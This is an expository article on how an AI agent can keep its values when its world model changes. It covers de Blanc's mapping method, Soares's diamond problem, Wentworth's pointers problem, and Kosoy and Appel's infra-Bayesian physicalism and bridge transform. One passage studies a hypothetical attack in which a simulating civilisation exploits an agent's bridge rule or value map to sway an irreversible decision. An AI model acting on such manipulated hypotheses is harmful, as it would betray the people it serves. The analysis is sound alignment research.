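De Blanc's method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the previous state and the action, and the new state fixes the probability of each observation. The agent has an old model with a utility function $U$ and wants to move to a new one. It looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each new state $t$ into a probability distribution over old states $s$. The utility of a new state is then an average of old utilities:

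$$U_{\text{new}}(t)=\sum_{s}\phi(s\mid t)\,U(s)$$

To find $\phi$, the method also uses a second map $\psi$ from old states to new ones. Starting from a new state, the agent can translate it with $\phi$, predict the effect of an action in the old model, and translate the result back with $\psi$. This should come close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar observations. De Blanc chooses the pair of maps that minimises the total mismatch:

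$$\sum_{a}\Bigl[D(T_1^a\,\|\,\psi T_0^a\phi)+D(T_0^a\,\|\,\phi T_1^a\psi)\Bigr]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

Here $T^a$ holds the probabilities of moving between states after action $a$, and $A$ holds the probabilities of observations. Subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, added up over all starting states. For a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$, the divergence is $\sum p\log_2(p/q)$, which is zero if the two agree. If something is certain to happen, the divergence is 1 bit when the approximation gives it a probability of one half, and infinite when the approximation gives it a probability of zero.

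De Blanc tried this on an agent whose world model changes from a corridor with four places to one with five. The agent can step left or right, observes only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and has the goal of being at the right end. His program started from random mappings between the two models and improved them in small steps. It stopped at several different solutions, but the best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old inner places. The agent's goal is therefore still to be at the right end.

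This case is easy because the agent can see the right end and could have stated its goal in terms of observations. If it had valued the second place from the left, the same map would give the five places utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The 0.503 measures how closely the middle of the new corridor behaves like that place in the old one, which may be unrelated to why the agent wanted to be there.

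The method can also leave the agent's values undecided. In one example, a machine tosses a coin behind a shutter. The agent's old model of the machine has three states, and the new model has four.

| Model | State | Shutter | Pressing the button leads to | Waiting leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Ready | Open | Heads or tails, equally likely | Ready |
| Old | Heads | Closed | Ready | Heads |
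| Old | Tails | Closed | Ready | Tails |
| New | 1 and 2 | Open | 3 or 4, equally likely | 1 or 2, equally likely |
| New | 3 | Closed | 1 or 2, equally likely | 3 |
| New | 4 | Closed | 1 or 2, equally likely | 4 |

The agent values heads at 1 and the other old states at 0. States 1 and 2 must translate as "ready", since any other translation would give some probability to a closed shutter, while the new model gives an open shutter probability 1. Suppose $\phi$ translates state 3 as heads and state 4 as tails, and $\psi$ translates heads back to state 3, tails back to state 4, and "ready" to states 1 and 2 with equal probability. The two models' predictions then match exactly. For example, state 1 translates as "ready", and the old model predicts that pressing the button from there leads to heads or tails with equal probability. This translates back to states 3 and 4 with equal probability,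 as the new model predicts.

Translating state 3 as tails and state 4 as heads also gives a mismatch of zero, but it leads to the opposite choice. An agent that knows the machine is in state 3 should wait if that state means heads and press the button if it means tails. Translating each of the two states as an even mixture of heads and tails does not help. It raises the mismatch to 4 bits because it wrongly implies that the coin may turn over while the agent waits.

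The tie follows from de Blanc's requirement that the map depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states. Heads and tails play identical roles in the old model, so comparing structures cannot separate them. The formula uses only dynamics and observations, not the agent's beliefs about the current state, though those beliefs might break the tie. If the agent was 90% sure of heads before the change, and the new model gives state 3 a probability of 90%, then state 3 is probably heads.

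### Diamonds and ghosts

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, sets aside the question of what people value by giving the agent a very simple goal, to make diamond. The agent's score is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. As with AIXI, each hypothesis is a program combined with a history of actions and observations. To compute the score, the agent has to find the atoms in the program's workings, even though the program may have no variables labelled as atoms. Soares calls this the ontology identification problem.

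Designers might specify values in a way that works only for the agent's first world model. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives an example in which designers write a tool that finds atoms in an atomic model of physics. The agent then comes to favour a nuclear model, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons rather than atoms. The tool finds no carbon in the new model, so every outcome in it scores zero, and the agent's choices depend only on any other models it still considers possible.

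Suppose one plan makes a tonne of diamond if the nuclear model is right, another makes a gram if the atomic model is right, and each makes nothing otherwise. Even if the agent gives the nuclear model a probability of 99.9999%, it chooses the second plan, because it scores the first at zero and the second at a millionth of a gram. Ideally, the agent would work out that a nucleus with six protons belongs to a carbon atom. Soares suggests that the agent might reinterpret its original examples of diamond using the new model, but thinks that stating this precisely will require new ideas.

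Translation is also necessary when one agent tries to serve another. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, considers an AI system that is trying to help a person. Her values mostly concern latent variables in her model of the world, which are things she infers rather than senses directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. For example, she wants a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be alive and happy, even if she will never find out. The pointers problem is to determine what in the world, or in the AI system's model, corresponds to these variables, and what it means for them to correspond. The system may make poor predictions if it uses her model, but her utility function may be undefined in a better one.

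Asking her to rank the system's possible actions does not avoid this problem. She may be unable to predict what the actions would lead to, and her model may not even have variables for them. Wentworth's example is someone from a premodern society trying to judge genetic engineering.

Some latent variables have counterparts even in very different models. An alien could still discover trees, for example, because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. But a person may also value the happiness of ghosts, and want them to really be happy, even though ghosts don't exist. De Blanc's method cannot indicate that a variable has no counterpart, because it must map every new state to a mixture of old states. If every old state contains ghosts, the method assigns every new state a definite level of ghostly happiness. After she stops believing in ghosts, the person might drop the concern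 or come to care about how people remember the dead. The right choice is partly a question about her values, because it depends on why she cared about ghosts.

### A translation in every hypothesis

De Blanc suggests that, before switching the agent on, programmers could translate its utility function into every ontology it might adopt. More generally, they could fix one set of value states $\Phi_0$, with a utility function $u$ over them, and give each hypothesis a map $\nu$ from its own states into $\Phi_0$. A physical state $x$ then has utility $u(\nu(x))$. The utility function still applies when the agent changes its model, because each model comes with its own map into $\Phi_0$.

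No designer can foresee every physical theory, so the agent's prior has to cover maps as well as theories, with less weight on longer maps. The designer can narrow the choice of map by specifying roughly how value states change over time. For example, if plants in the value model die without water, a map cannot count something that has been dry for years as a living plant.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel object to this answer in their work on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which hypotheses link computations to physics. They published it in late 2021, according to AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). They argue that $\nu$ is a bridge rule, with the same faults as the bridge rules that connect physics to an agent's observations. The laws of physics do not single out any observer, so to predict what its camera will show, an agent must add a rule that locates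 the camera in the physical state and turns what happens there into pixels. Similarly, $\nu$ must locate plants or diamonds.

The rule makes each hypothesis more complex. Kosoy and Appel accept that it is short compared with a full description of the state of the universe, but think it is probably longer than the laws of physics. A simplicity prior may then favour a hypothesis with more complicated laws because its rule is simpler. Suppose the true laws take 400 bits to describe and need a rule of 1,000 bits, while more complicated false laws take 450 bits and need a rule of 940. The false hypothesis is 10 bits shorter overall, so the prior gives it about a thousand times as much weight as the true one.

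A bridge rule also makes certain events artificially simple to describe. Saying that every pixel is black takes few bits, but saying the same thing in terms of particles takes very many, even though covering a camera with a towel is physically unremarkable. A hypothesis can therefore add, in few bits, that the laws of physics change once every pixel is black. If this addition takes 20 bits, the hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one, and it keeps that relative weight until somebody covers the camera. With a map into value terms, the artificially simple events are those involving the things the agent values. For example, an agent that values paperclips might have to take seriously the hypothesis that a constant of nature doubles if all paperclips are red.

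Finally, some hypotheses may contain agents that exploit the map. A simple set of physical laws might produce a civilisation that wants to influence worlds like ours. It could simulate our agent's surroundings and make the results unusually easy to locate and read, so the hypothesis that the agent is in the simulation would need only a short bridge rule. The simulation could match reality for years and then diverge just when the agent has to make an irreversible decision. To exploit $\nu$, the civilisation could write a description of our world in value terms into the microscopic details of its own world. Kosoy and Appel point out that the attack works only if the agent can predict the civilisation's motives in some detail.

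### How much a few bits matter

A defender of bridge rules can reply that they take few bits to specify and that an agent learns them quickly. Under a simplicity prior, a rule of 1,000 bits adds at most 1,000 bits to the bound on the agent's total logarithmic loss, however long the agent runs, and a video camera can deliver that much data in a fraction of a second.

This reply is largely right about predicting observations. Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learning methods may take much longer than this bound suggests. In one of their examples, an agent gets no reward until it enters the correct password. A 20-bit password takes about 500,000 attempts on average, and ten more bits multiply that number by about a thousand, so a short description does not guarantee quick learning. But learning a bridge rule is quite different from guessing a password, because even a roughly correct rule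 helps to predict what the camera will show.

The possibility of a hostile simulation is harder to dismiss, because it depends on the ratio between the weights of two hypotheses. A difference of 100 bits adds little to the agent's total loss, but it makes one starting weight about $10^{30}$ times the other. If the hypotheses make the same predictions until the decisive moment, evidence does not change this ratio. However, the simulation hypothesis can save at most the bits that the true bridge rule takes, and it must also describe the civilisation's laws and why the civilisation simulates this agent instead of another. Nobody knows how many bits these descriptions take, so it is unclear whether such hypotheses would ever outweigh the true one.

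The reply has a more basic flaw when the rule concerns values. Experience can correct a rule that translates physics into pixels because that rule makes predictions, but the map $\nu$ makes none. Value maps can therefore be ranked only by length, as with Hibbard's equally predictive models. If the intended map takes 300 bits and one that counts photographs of plants as plants takes 290, the wrong map starts with about a thousand times the weight and never loses that advantage.

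Giving the value states their own dynamics rules out many wrong maps, including this one, because photographs do not wilt when they aren't watered. It cannot distinguish between maps that fit the dynamics equally well, as with heads and tails in the coin machine. An agent could also learn from people's corrections, but it would need to know how those corrections relate to $\nu$, and physics alone does not determine that.

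### Agents outside the world have the same problem

The problem arises even when the agent is not part of its world. Wentworth explicitly assumes a Cartesian boundary between the person and her environment. The Alignment Forum page *ontology identification* discusses a diamond-making agent that has unlimited computing power, runs on a processor outside its environment and meets no agents like itself, yet still has to find the diamonds in its model. The problem comes from having values about the world, and AIXI avoids it because it values only its percepts, which remain the same whatever model it uses.

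An embedded agent has fewer ways to cope when its world model changes. It cannot safely fall back on valuing its observations, because a new theory of physics may describe its camera's input in new terms. De Blanc's method also relies on a boundary between agent and world. It compares two models by their responses to the same actions and by the observations they predict, so both must already use the same lists of actions and observations. De Blanc leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change. If a hypothesis describes only physics, a bridge rule has to supply the actions and observations before the method can compare it with another model.

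Kosoy and Appel propose stating values in terms of the computations that a world runs and their results, which do not depend on any physical theory. They work out which computations a world runs with a single operation, the bridge transform, instead of a separate map for each hypothesis.

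## Working out which computations a world runs

An agent whose values concern computations has to find out which computations its world runs, but a physicist's description of the world doesn't list them. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent derives the list from its beliefs about how the results of computations and the state of the physical world depend on each other. Kosoy and Appel published the theory on the web forum LessWrong, with the proofs in separate posts. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later article, describes the framework as still somewhat tentative.

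### Beliefs without exact probabilities

The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, an approach to learning and choice for agents whose hypotheses may all be incomplete. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy discussed an agent that sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a pattern the agent could learn, but the agent knows nothing about the bits on odd days. A Bayesian agent might treat the odd-day bits as fair coin tosses. If two-thirds of them are zeros, none of its hypotheses is true, and it may fail to learn even the even-day pattern. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the even-day bits exactly and allow every distribution for the odd-day bits, so it remains true whatever the odd-day bits are.

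Kosoy and Appel represent such beliefs with contributions. A contribution $\theta$ on a finite set $X$ gives each element a weight of zero or more, and the weights sum to at most one. A belief is a set $\Theta$ of contributions, with no weights among them. For a loss function $f$, the agent uses the worst-case expectation:

$$\Theta(f)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \sum_{x\in X}\theta(x)\,f(x)$$

Suppose an agent considers any probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.6 possible. Getting wet has a loss of 10, staying dry without an umbrella has a loss of 0, and carrying an umbrella has a loss of 5 whether or not it rains. The worst-case expected loss without the umbrella is 6, at a probability of 0.6, so the agent takes the umbrella. An agent that used the midpoint, 0.4, would expect a loss of 4 without the umbrella and would leave it at home.

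If $f$ is 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise, $\Theta(f)$ is the event's upper probability, the highest probability the belief allows. In the example, the upper probability is 0.6 for rain and 0.8 for dry weather, so upper probabilities can add up to more than one.

The set must be closed and convex, which means it contains all limits and mixtures of its members. It must also contain every contribution obtained by removing weight from a member. Including these contributions doesn't change the worst case when losses are never negative, because removing weight cannot raise the expected loss. But it lets the agent delete possibilities without rescaling the remaining weights.

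### One belief about programs and physics

The agent considers a finite list of programs. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of all ways of assigning an output to every program on the list. With two programs that each return 0 or 1, $\Gamma$ has four elements: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one of them is mathematically possible, but an agent that hasn't run the programs doesn't know which.

Every element of $\Gamma$ assigns an output even to programs that never halt. Kosoy explained on AXRP that this is harmless, because the agent will never see evidence about the output of such a program and so stays uncertain about it.

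Let $\Phi$ be the set of possible physical states. A state can be a complete history of the universe, and each hypothesis may have its own $\Phi$. One hypothesis might describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms of quantum fields, with no map from either into a fixed set of value states.

A physicalist hypothesis consists of a set $\Phi$ and a belief $\Theta$ about pairs $(y,x)$, where $y$ is an element of $\Gamma$ and $x$ is a physical state. At least one contribution in $\Theta$ must have a total weight of one. The belief covers $y$ and $x$ together because they may depend on each other. For example, when someone runs a program on a computer, she is unsure what the program returns and what number will appear on the screen, but she is confident that the two will match.

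The agent's prior covers many such hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel want it to favour simple ones, but they leave the exact prior undefined.

### When the physical state would have been different

By Kosoy's informal test, a world runs a computation if its physical state would have been different had the computation had a different result. To suppose that a program returns 0, the agent keeps only the contributions that give no weight to any other output, and works out what they imply about the physical state. It does the same for the other outputs, then compares the resulting distributions over physical states. If they don't overlap, the world certainly runs the program. If they partly overlap, the agent gets a probability that the world runs it. If they are identical, the world may not be running it.

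The test counts a very broad range of things as running a computation. Tiles laid in seven rows of nine run the calculation 7 × 9, because there would have been a different number of tiles if the product had been different. A predictor that works out an agent's choice by proof runs the agent's program just as much as one that executes the code, since the contents of the box depend on the program's output in both cases. The test also resolves the puzzle of the foreign calculator that might be using its minus sign backwards, because its display varies with the sum on both interpretations.

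The test excludes MacAskill's example of an economy that happens to match an agent's algorithm, as long as the economy would have been the same if the algorithm had returned something else. But that judgement has to come from the agent's hypothesis $\Theta$, which, like Dai's mathematical intuition, must already include what would follow from outputs that the program doesn't return.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked whether somebody has to specify which physical situations correspond to which programs. Kosoy replied that the prior allows any link, or none, and that the agent narrows the possibilities using evidence. This is plausible for ordinary computers. Suppose an agent works out the one-bit outputs of 1,000 programs by hand, then sees a computer display the same 1,000 bits. The hypothesis that the screen shows the output of whatever program someone types in predicts every bit, while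 a hypothesis that treats the display as random gives the match a probability of $2^{-1000}$. Evidence helps much less with a link that matters only once, such as the link between a program and a predictor the agent will meet a single time.

### The bridge transform

To make the test exact, Kosoy and Appel add to each pair $(y,x)$ a set $\alpha \subseteq \Gamma$ of the output assignments that the physical state leaves open. If every assignment in $\alpha$ gives a program the same output, and $\alpha$ doesn't restrict the outputs of the other programs, then the world runs only that program.

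The set can also describe cases in between. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when two programs return the same bit. If the lamp is on, $\alpha$ is {00, 11}, so the physical state determines that the outputs match but not which bit they share.

The bridge transform turns the belief $\Theta$ about pairs into a belief $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ about triples $(y,\alpha,x)$. A contribution $\theta$ on triples belongs to $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if it meets two conditions:

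$$\text{1. }\ \theta(y,\alpha,x)>0\ \text{ only if }\ y\in\alpha$$

$$\text{2. }\ \theta_s\in\Theta\ \text{ for every function } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma,\quad\text{where}\quad \theta_s(y',x)=\sum_{\alpha\ni y'}\ \ \sum_{y:\,s(y)=y'}\theta(y,\alpha,x)$$

Under condition 1, the true outputs must be among those that the physical state leaves open. Condition 2 describes a procedure:

1. Choose any rule $s$ for replacing one assignment of outputs with another, and apply it throughout.
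2. Delete the weight wherever the new assignment is outside $\alpha$.
3. Forget $\alpha$ and add up what remains for each pair.
4. Check that the result is one of the contributions that $\Theta$ already allowed.

If the physical state leaves an output open, changing that output while keeping the physics the same must not produce anything the original belief excludes.

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* restates condition 2 in terms of expectations. The condition holds exactly when, for every function that assigns pairs values between 0 and 1, the expectation after the replacement is at most the worst-case expectation under $\Theta$. This version is easier to check by hand.

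### One program and a lamp

Suppose there is a single program that returns 0 or 1, and the physical state is just whether a lamp is on. The lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and with probability 0.3 if the output is 1. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output, so it allows any probability from 0 to 1 that the output is 1.

If the world doesn't run the program, $\alpha$ is {0, 1}. Suppose a contribution gives weight 0.5 to the case where the output is 0, the lamp is on and the world doesn't run the program, and suppose $s$ replaces every output with 1. Since 1 is in $\alpha$, the contribution keeps the full 0.5, which moves to "output 1, lamp on". But the original belief gives that pair an upper probability of only 0.3, so the transform excludes the contribution.

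With the lamp on, the weight for not running the program can therefore be at most 0.3, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.3. With the lamp off, it can be at most 0.1. The upper probability that the world doesn't run the program is the sum of these two bounds, 0.4. The table shows how the original probabilities split when as much weight as possible goes to not running the program.

| Output | Lamp | Probability given the output | Program not run | Program run |
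|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | On | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0 | Off | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | On | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | Off | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Kosoy and Appel prove that for one program with two possible outputs, this upper probability is one minus the total variation distance between the two distributions. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, here (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6.

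The same lamp could ignore the program with probability 0.4, in which case it comes on three times out of four, and with probability 0.6 be on exactly when the output is 0. This reproduces all four probabilities, and any description of this kind that does so must make the lamp depend on the program at least 60% of the time.

### How the transform behaves

This definition may not be the right one. Kosoy and Appel say that they justify it mainly by its mathematical properties, and that the intuition about changing outputs freely came later. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also questions the use of every function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to itself, because an element of $\Gamma$ is a list of outputs for particular programs and an arbitrary function ignores that structure. The article's results mainly require functions that can turn any assignment into any other, so they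 might still hold under a different definition.

The transform preserves the original belief. If the agent forgets $\alpha$ afterwards, it has exactly the belief it started with. Half of this follows from condition 2 with the rule that leaves every output unchanged. For the other half, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* takes any contribution in $\Theta$ and pairs each assignment $y$ with the set $\{y\}$, which means that the world runs every program. Any replacement that changes $y$ moves it outside $\{y\}$, so the procedure deletes that weight. What remains is never larger than the original contribution, so it is also in $\Theta$, which contains all such smaller contributions.

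Repeating the transform also leaves the result unchanged. Suppose the agent discards the lamp and treats $\alpha$ itself as the physical state. In the division shown in the table, output 0 leads to {0, 1} with probability 0.4 and to {0} with probability 0.6, while output 1 leads to {0, 1} with probability 0.4 and to {1} with probability 0.6. The distance between these distributions is again 0.6, so the upper probability is again 0.4.

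A more detailed physical description can make the result more precise, but never less. Suppose the lamp is a faulty indicator on a machine that always runs the program and stores the output in a memory cell. An agent that describes only the lamp has to allow a probability of up to 0.4 that the program doesn't run. If it adds the memory cell to the description, the two outputs lead to states that never overlap, and this upper probability falls to zero. Adding detail that depends on the program only through the lamp, such as the random flight of a moth attracted by the light, doesn't change the upper probability.

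The transform can establish that a world runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because a more detailed description might reveal a process that depends on the program's output. Kosoy's example on AXRP is that there may be unknown structures beneath quantum fields that carry out further computations. The upper probability that a world runs any given program is therefore always one. A later, conservative version of the transform can rule programs out.

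Merging hypotheses can lose information about which programs the world runs. Under one hypothesis, the lamp is on exactly when the program returns 1, and under another it is on exactly when the program returns 0. Each implies that the world runs the program. But if the agent merges them with equal weights, the lamp is on half the time whatever the program returns, so the merged hypothesis no longer implies that the world runs the program. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by transforming each hypothesis separately and then averaging the results. They prove that transforming the mixture gives the same answer if each physical state also records which hypothesis it belongs to.

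An agent that is unsure how the lamp is wired can thus get different answers depending on whether it treats the wiring as a choice between hypotheses or as chance within one hypothesis. Causal evaluation is similarly sensitive to how the modeller divides up uncertainty. Including the wiring in the physical state solves the problem here, but the agent has to know to include it.

Which computations a world runs also depends on what the agent treats as mathematics. Kosoy (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, proves a general result about this, which applies to the lamp that shows whether two programs agree. If the agent ignores program B and asks only about A, the lamp gives no information, so A may not be running. If the agent treats B's output as part of the physical state, the lamp and B's output together determine A's output, so the world runs A. If the agent keeps both as programs and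 fills in B's output after the transform, it gets at least as much information as it would by treating B's output as physical.

These results assume finite sets of programs and physical states. Without that assumption, one of them fails, namely that a small change in a hypothesis makes only a small change in the transform. Suppose that a lamp's brightness can take any value between 0 and 1, and that it is exactly 0.5 if the program returns 0 and exactly $0.5+1/n$ if it returns 1. For every $n$, the two states are distinct and the world certainly runs the program. In the limit, the states are the same and the world may not run the program. An exact physical difference therefore counts as much as a large one, even if it is too small to measure. If the brightness also varied randomly, the two distributions would overlap, and the probability that the world runs the program would change gradually.

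### Finding the agent in the world

The agent's own program is on the list too, once for each history it could receive as input. This lets the agent compare a purely physical hypothesis with its experience. On AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of checking whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent first supposes that it would raise its left hand on seeing a red room, then that it would raise its right hand. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the world runs the agent's program with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that experience. If no such room exists and nobody predicts what the agent would do in one, the physical world is the same in both cases.

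This removes the need for a bridge rule between physics and the agent's observations. The agent instead needs its own source code to recognise itself. A program can obtain a copy of its own code by a standard technique called quining.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* tries this on a simple agent that writes its observations and actions on a memory tape in a quantum environment. For each policy, the hypothesis gives the distribution of each measurable quantity by the Born rule, the standard rule for quantum probabilities, but leaves the correlations between them unspecified. The article then calculates the upper probability that the world doesn't run the agent on a given set of histories.

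The upper probability that the world runs none of a set of histories does not always equal the standard probability that none of them occurs, and the world may run the agent on several incompatible histories. The article therefore treats the theory as a kind of many-worlds interpretation. It also proves bounds that connect the two probabilities. If the set is almost certain under standard quantum mechanics, the upper probability is close to zero, and if the set is very unlikely, the upper probability is close to one. For probabilities in between, the transform can differ from standard quantum mechanics.

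### Why one probability distribution isn't enough

The transform gives almost no information if the agent's belief is an ordinary probability distribution. Suppose an agent thinks a program is equally likely to return 0 or 1, and an unconnected lamp is equally likely to be on or off, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. Since the lamp has nothing to do with the program, the transform ought to allow for the possibility that the world doesn't run the program.

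Suppose a contribution with a total weight of one gives a weight of 0.1 to "output 0, lamp on, program not run". Let $s$ change 0 to 1 and leave 1 unchanged. The pair "output 1, lamp on" then has a weight of 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, which exceeds the 0.25 that the belief allows. So every contribution with a total weight of one implies that the world runs the program. Contributions with smaller totals can allow for the program not being run, but only by leaving out part of the original probability.

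Thus, assigning a definite probability to each output has the same effect as a physical trace of the output. Under complete Knightian uncertainty, all the weight on output 0 can move to output 1 without exceeding any limit, and only the link with the lamp can prevent this.

The agent also needs this uncertainty about its own output to compare its options. To suppose that it takes an action, it deletes the weight on every other action without rescaling what remains. If its belief were a single distribution that gave the action a probability of 0.1, at most 0.1 of the weight would remain. An action certain to cause a loss of 10 would then have an expected loss of at most 1, and an action the agent was sure it wouldn't take would have an expected loss of 0, the lowest possible. If the agent instead allows every probability for its own action, one of the allowed distributions gives the action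 a probability of 1, so the worst-case expected loss is the full 10.

Unlike conditioning, this procedure never divides by the probability of an action, but the agent has to treat its own choice as completely open, however well it knows itself. This requirement is close to Spohn's ban on act probabilities, except that the agent's choice stays in the model, linked to everything that depends on it, so the model can include predictors and copies.

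### Whether there is a fact about what is running

Because the approach needs uncertainty about programs' outputs, which programs a world runs seems to depend on what the person asking already knows. Kosoy and Appel discuss this doubt about the whole approach. If a hypothesis includes some fact about the outputs of programs, the transform always treats that fact as settled by physics, because the excluded outputs can never be in $\alpha$. Suppose Ann and Ben look at the same unconnected lamp, and Ann has worked out that a program returns 0 but Ben hasn't. Ann's hypothesis leaves only one output possible, so she concludes that the world runs the program. Ben's hypothesis leaves both outputs possible, so he allows that the world doesn't run it.

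Kosoy and Appel reply that Ann is part of the world. Once she has learned the output, her brain or notebook records it, so some physical state would have been different if the output had been different. If Ben knows that Ann reasons well, he must accept that the world determines whatever she has learned. They would then agree, but on a fact about Ann as well as the lamp.

This reply works if Ann's belief depends on the truth. Suppose instead that she guessed that a distant digit of $\pi$ is 7, became certain of it, and happened to be right. Her own hypothesis implies that physics settles the digit. But she would have guessed 7 whatever the digit was, so Ben has no reason to think that anything in the world depends on the digit. The reply therefore needs an account of when an agent has really learned a mathematical fact, and the transform doesn't provide one.

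Kosoy and Appel conclude only that instantiation may be objective in some sense. They hope for a theorem showing when physicalist agents must agree about which computations a world runs. Without one, two agents with the same loss function over computations could rank the same physical worlds differently because they know different mathematics. Kosoy and Appel are especially concerned about this when one agent is an AI system meant to minimise its user's loss.

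## Scoring policies and stating values in terms of computations

An agent that knows which computations a world runs still has to work out how good the result is and how its policy affects which computations run. Kosoy and Appel score each policy by its worst-case expected loss, which accounts for both. An agent that follows their theory, which they call a physicalist agent, chooses the policy with the lowest score.

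The agent starts from a prior that gives each hypothesis $\Theta_i$ a weight $\zeta_i$. It applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis and forgets the physical state, which leaves a belief $B_i$ about pairs $(y,\alpha)$. As before, $y$ assigns an output to every program, and $\alpha$ is the set of assignments that the physical state leaves open. Let $C^{\pi}$ be the set of pairs that are consistent with the agent following policy $\pi$. For a loss function $L$ that is never negative, the score is

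$$\text{Score}(\pi)=\sum_i \zeta_i\ \max_{\theta\in B_i}\ \sum_{(y,\alpha)\in C^{\pi}}\theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha)$$

The agent drops every pair outside $C^{\pi}$ and does not rescale the rest. Kosoy and Appel mix the beliefs before taking the worst case, which gives the same number.

The agent is pessimistic only within each hypothesis. Suppose it has two hypotheses, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. One policy has worst-case losses of 2 and 5 under them, and another has a loss of 3 under both. Their weighted average losses are 2.9 and 3, so the agent picks the first policy. A fully pessimistic agent would pick the second to avoid the possible loss of 5.

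The agent chooses its whole policy in advance, as in updateless decision theory, so evidence never removes a hypothesis. A hypothesis affects what the agent chooses to do in a situation only if that choice changes the loss under the hypothesis. A hypothesis in which the agent does not exist adds the same amount to every policy's score, and Kosoy said on AXRP that the agent can more or less ignore such a world. Hypotheses in which the world runs the agent on every possible history usually don't affect the choice either, because everything happens whatever the agent does.

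### Copies with false memories

The score depends on what it means for a pair to be consistent with a policy. Under the naive condition, the agent's program must return the action that $\pi$ prescribes for every history the program could receive. The score then reflects the actions of every copy of the agent, including a copy that somebody starts with invented memories.

Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two worlds. It runs a test on Monday, walks to a panel on Tuesday and presses a button on Wednesday. In world A, the test shows "a" and the blue button is right. In world B, it shows "b" and the red button is right. The agent loses 1 if it presses the wrong button. In world A, a prankster also runs the agent's program once, on a made-up record in which the test showed "b" and the agent then walked to the panel. If this copy presses red, the prankster destroys something worth 3. The agent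 presses blue after "a", and the table gives its average loss for each response to "b".

| Response to "b" | Naive condition | Fair condition |
|---|---|---|
| Press red | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Press blue | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Under the naive condition, the agent presses blue whatever the test shows, because pressing red after "b" would increase the loss in world A by more than it reduces it in world B. Kosoy and Appel's alternative, the fair condition, does not constrain the prankster's copy. The worst case then includes the loss of 3 under either policy, and the agent follows the test.

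The fair condition applies to a history only if it passes two checks:

1. At every earlier point in the history, the world really ran the agent's program on the record so far, and the program returned the action that the history records.
2. The history contains no false reports from the agent's computer. Kosoy and Appel give the agent a computer on which it can run other programs, and it is answerable only for what it does while the computer works correctly.

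The prankster's record fails the first check because nobody in world A ran the program on Tuesday's record, in which the test had shown "b". A record also fails if it shows the agent doing something it would never do. Daniel Filan asked on AXRP whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would break the chain. Kosoy answered that neither would, as long as the sequence of actions and observations carries on from where it stopped, so the continuity is logical rather than physical.

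Kosoy and Appel adopt the fair condition to allow for learning. An agent must trust its memory to learn, and no theorem can guarantee that it learns if it is held responsible for copies with false memories. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later account of the theory, also lists an uncorrupted memory among the assumptions needed for formal guarantees.

In the example, the naive agent loses only 0.5 on average, while the fair agent loses 1.5 because the prankster's copy runs the same program and presses red. The aim of minimising loss therefore does not support the fair condition here. The case for the condition has to be that one can imagine such a prankster for any memory, so an agent that guarded against all of them would never act on evidence.

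The protection also fails if the prankster runs the program on every step of the false story, because the record then passes both checks and the agent ignores the test again. The same distinction determines what the agent does in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the agent cares about its real bank balance, hears about the coin on one day and receives the request for 100 dollars on the next. The agent pays if the predictor runs the program through both days of the story in which the coin lands heads, but refuses if the predictor runs only the final step on a made-up record. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes physicalist agents as using functional decision theory, but with the fair condition they do so only for copies with a continuous past.

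Kosoy and Appel call their definition tentative. Their one result in its favour is that whether a pair is consistent with a policy depends only on what the policy does on histories it could produce. For example, if a policy always runs the test, its instructions for an agent that remembers refusing the test don't affect which pairs are consistent with it. The naive condition lacks this property because it covers every history.

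### Losses over an agent's own life

The loss function takes a pair $(y,\alpha)$, so it can depend on what programs return and on which of these results the world determines. It cannot refer to physical states, which differ between hypotheses. It also does not refer to a particular set of actions and observations. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes this as an advantage because it makes it easy to define when two agents want the same thing, even if they have different sensors. Kosoy and Appel hope this will make it easier to transfer a loss function from a person to an AI system.

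A selfish agent is an exception, because its loss function refers to its own source code. Suppose $\ell(d)$ is the loss of a complete life $d$, meaning a sequence of actions and observations up to a fixed time limit. The agent has experienced a history if the history passes the two checks and the world also ran the program on its last step. Let $X$ be the set of experienced histories. The loss is then

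$$L(y,\alpha)=\min_{h\in X}\ \max_{d\text{ extends }h}\ \ell(d)$$

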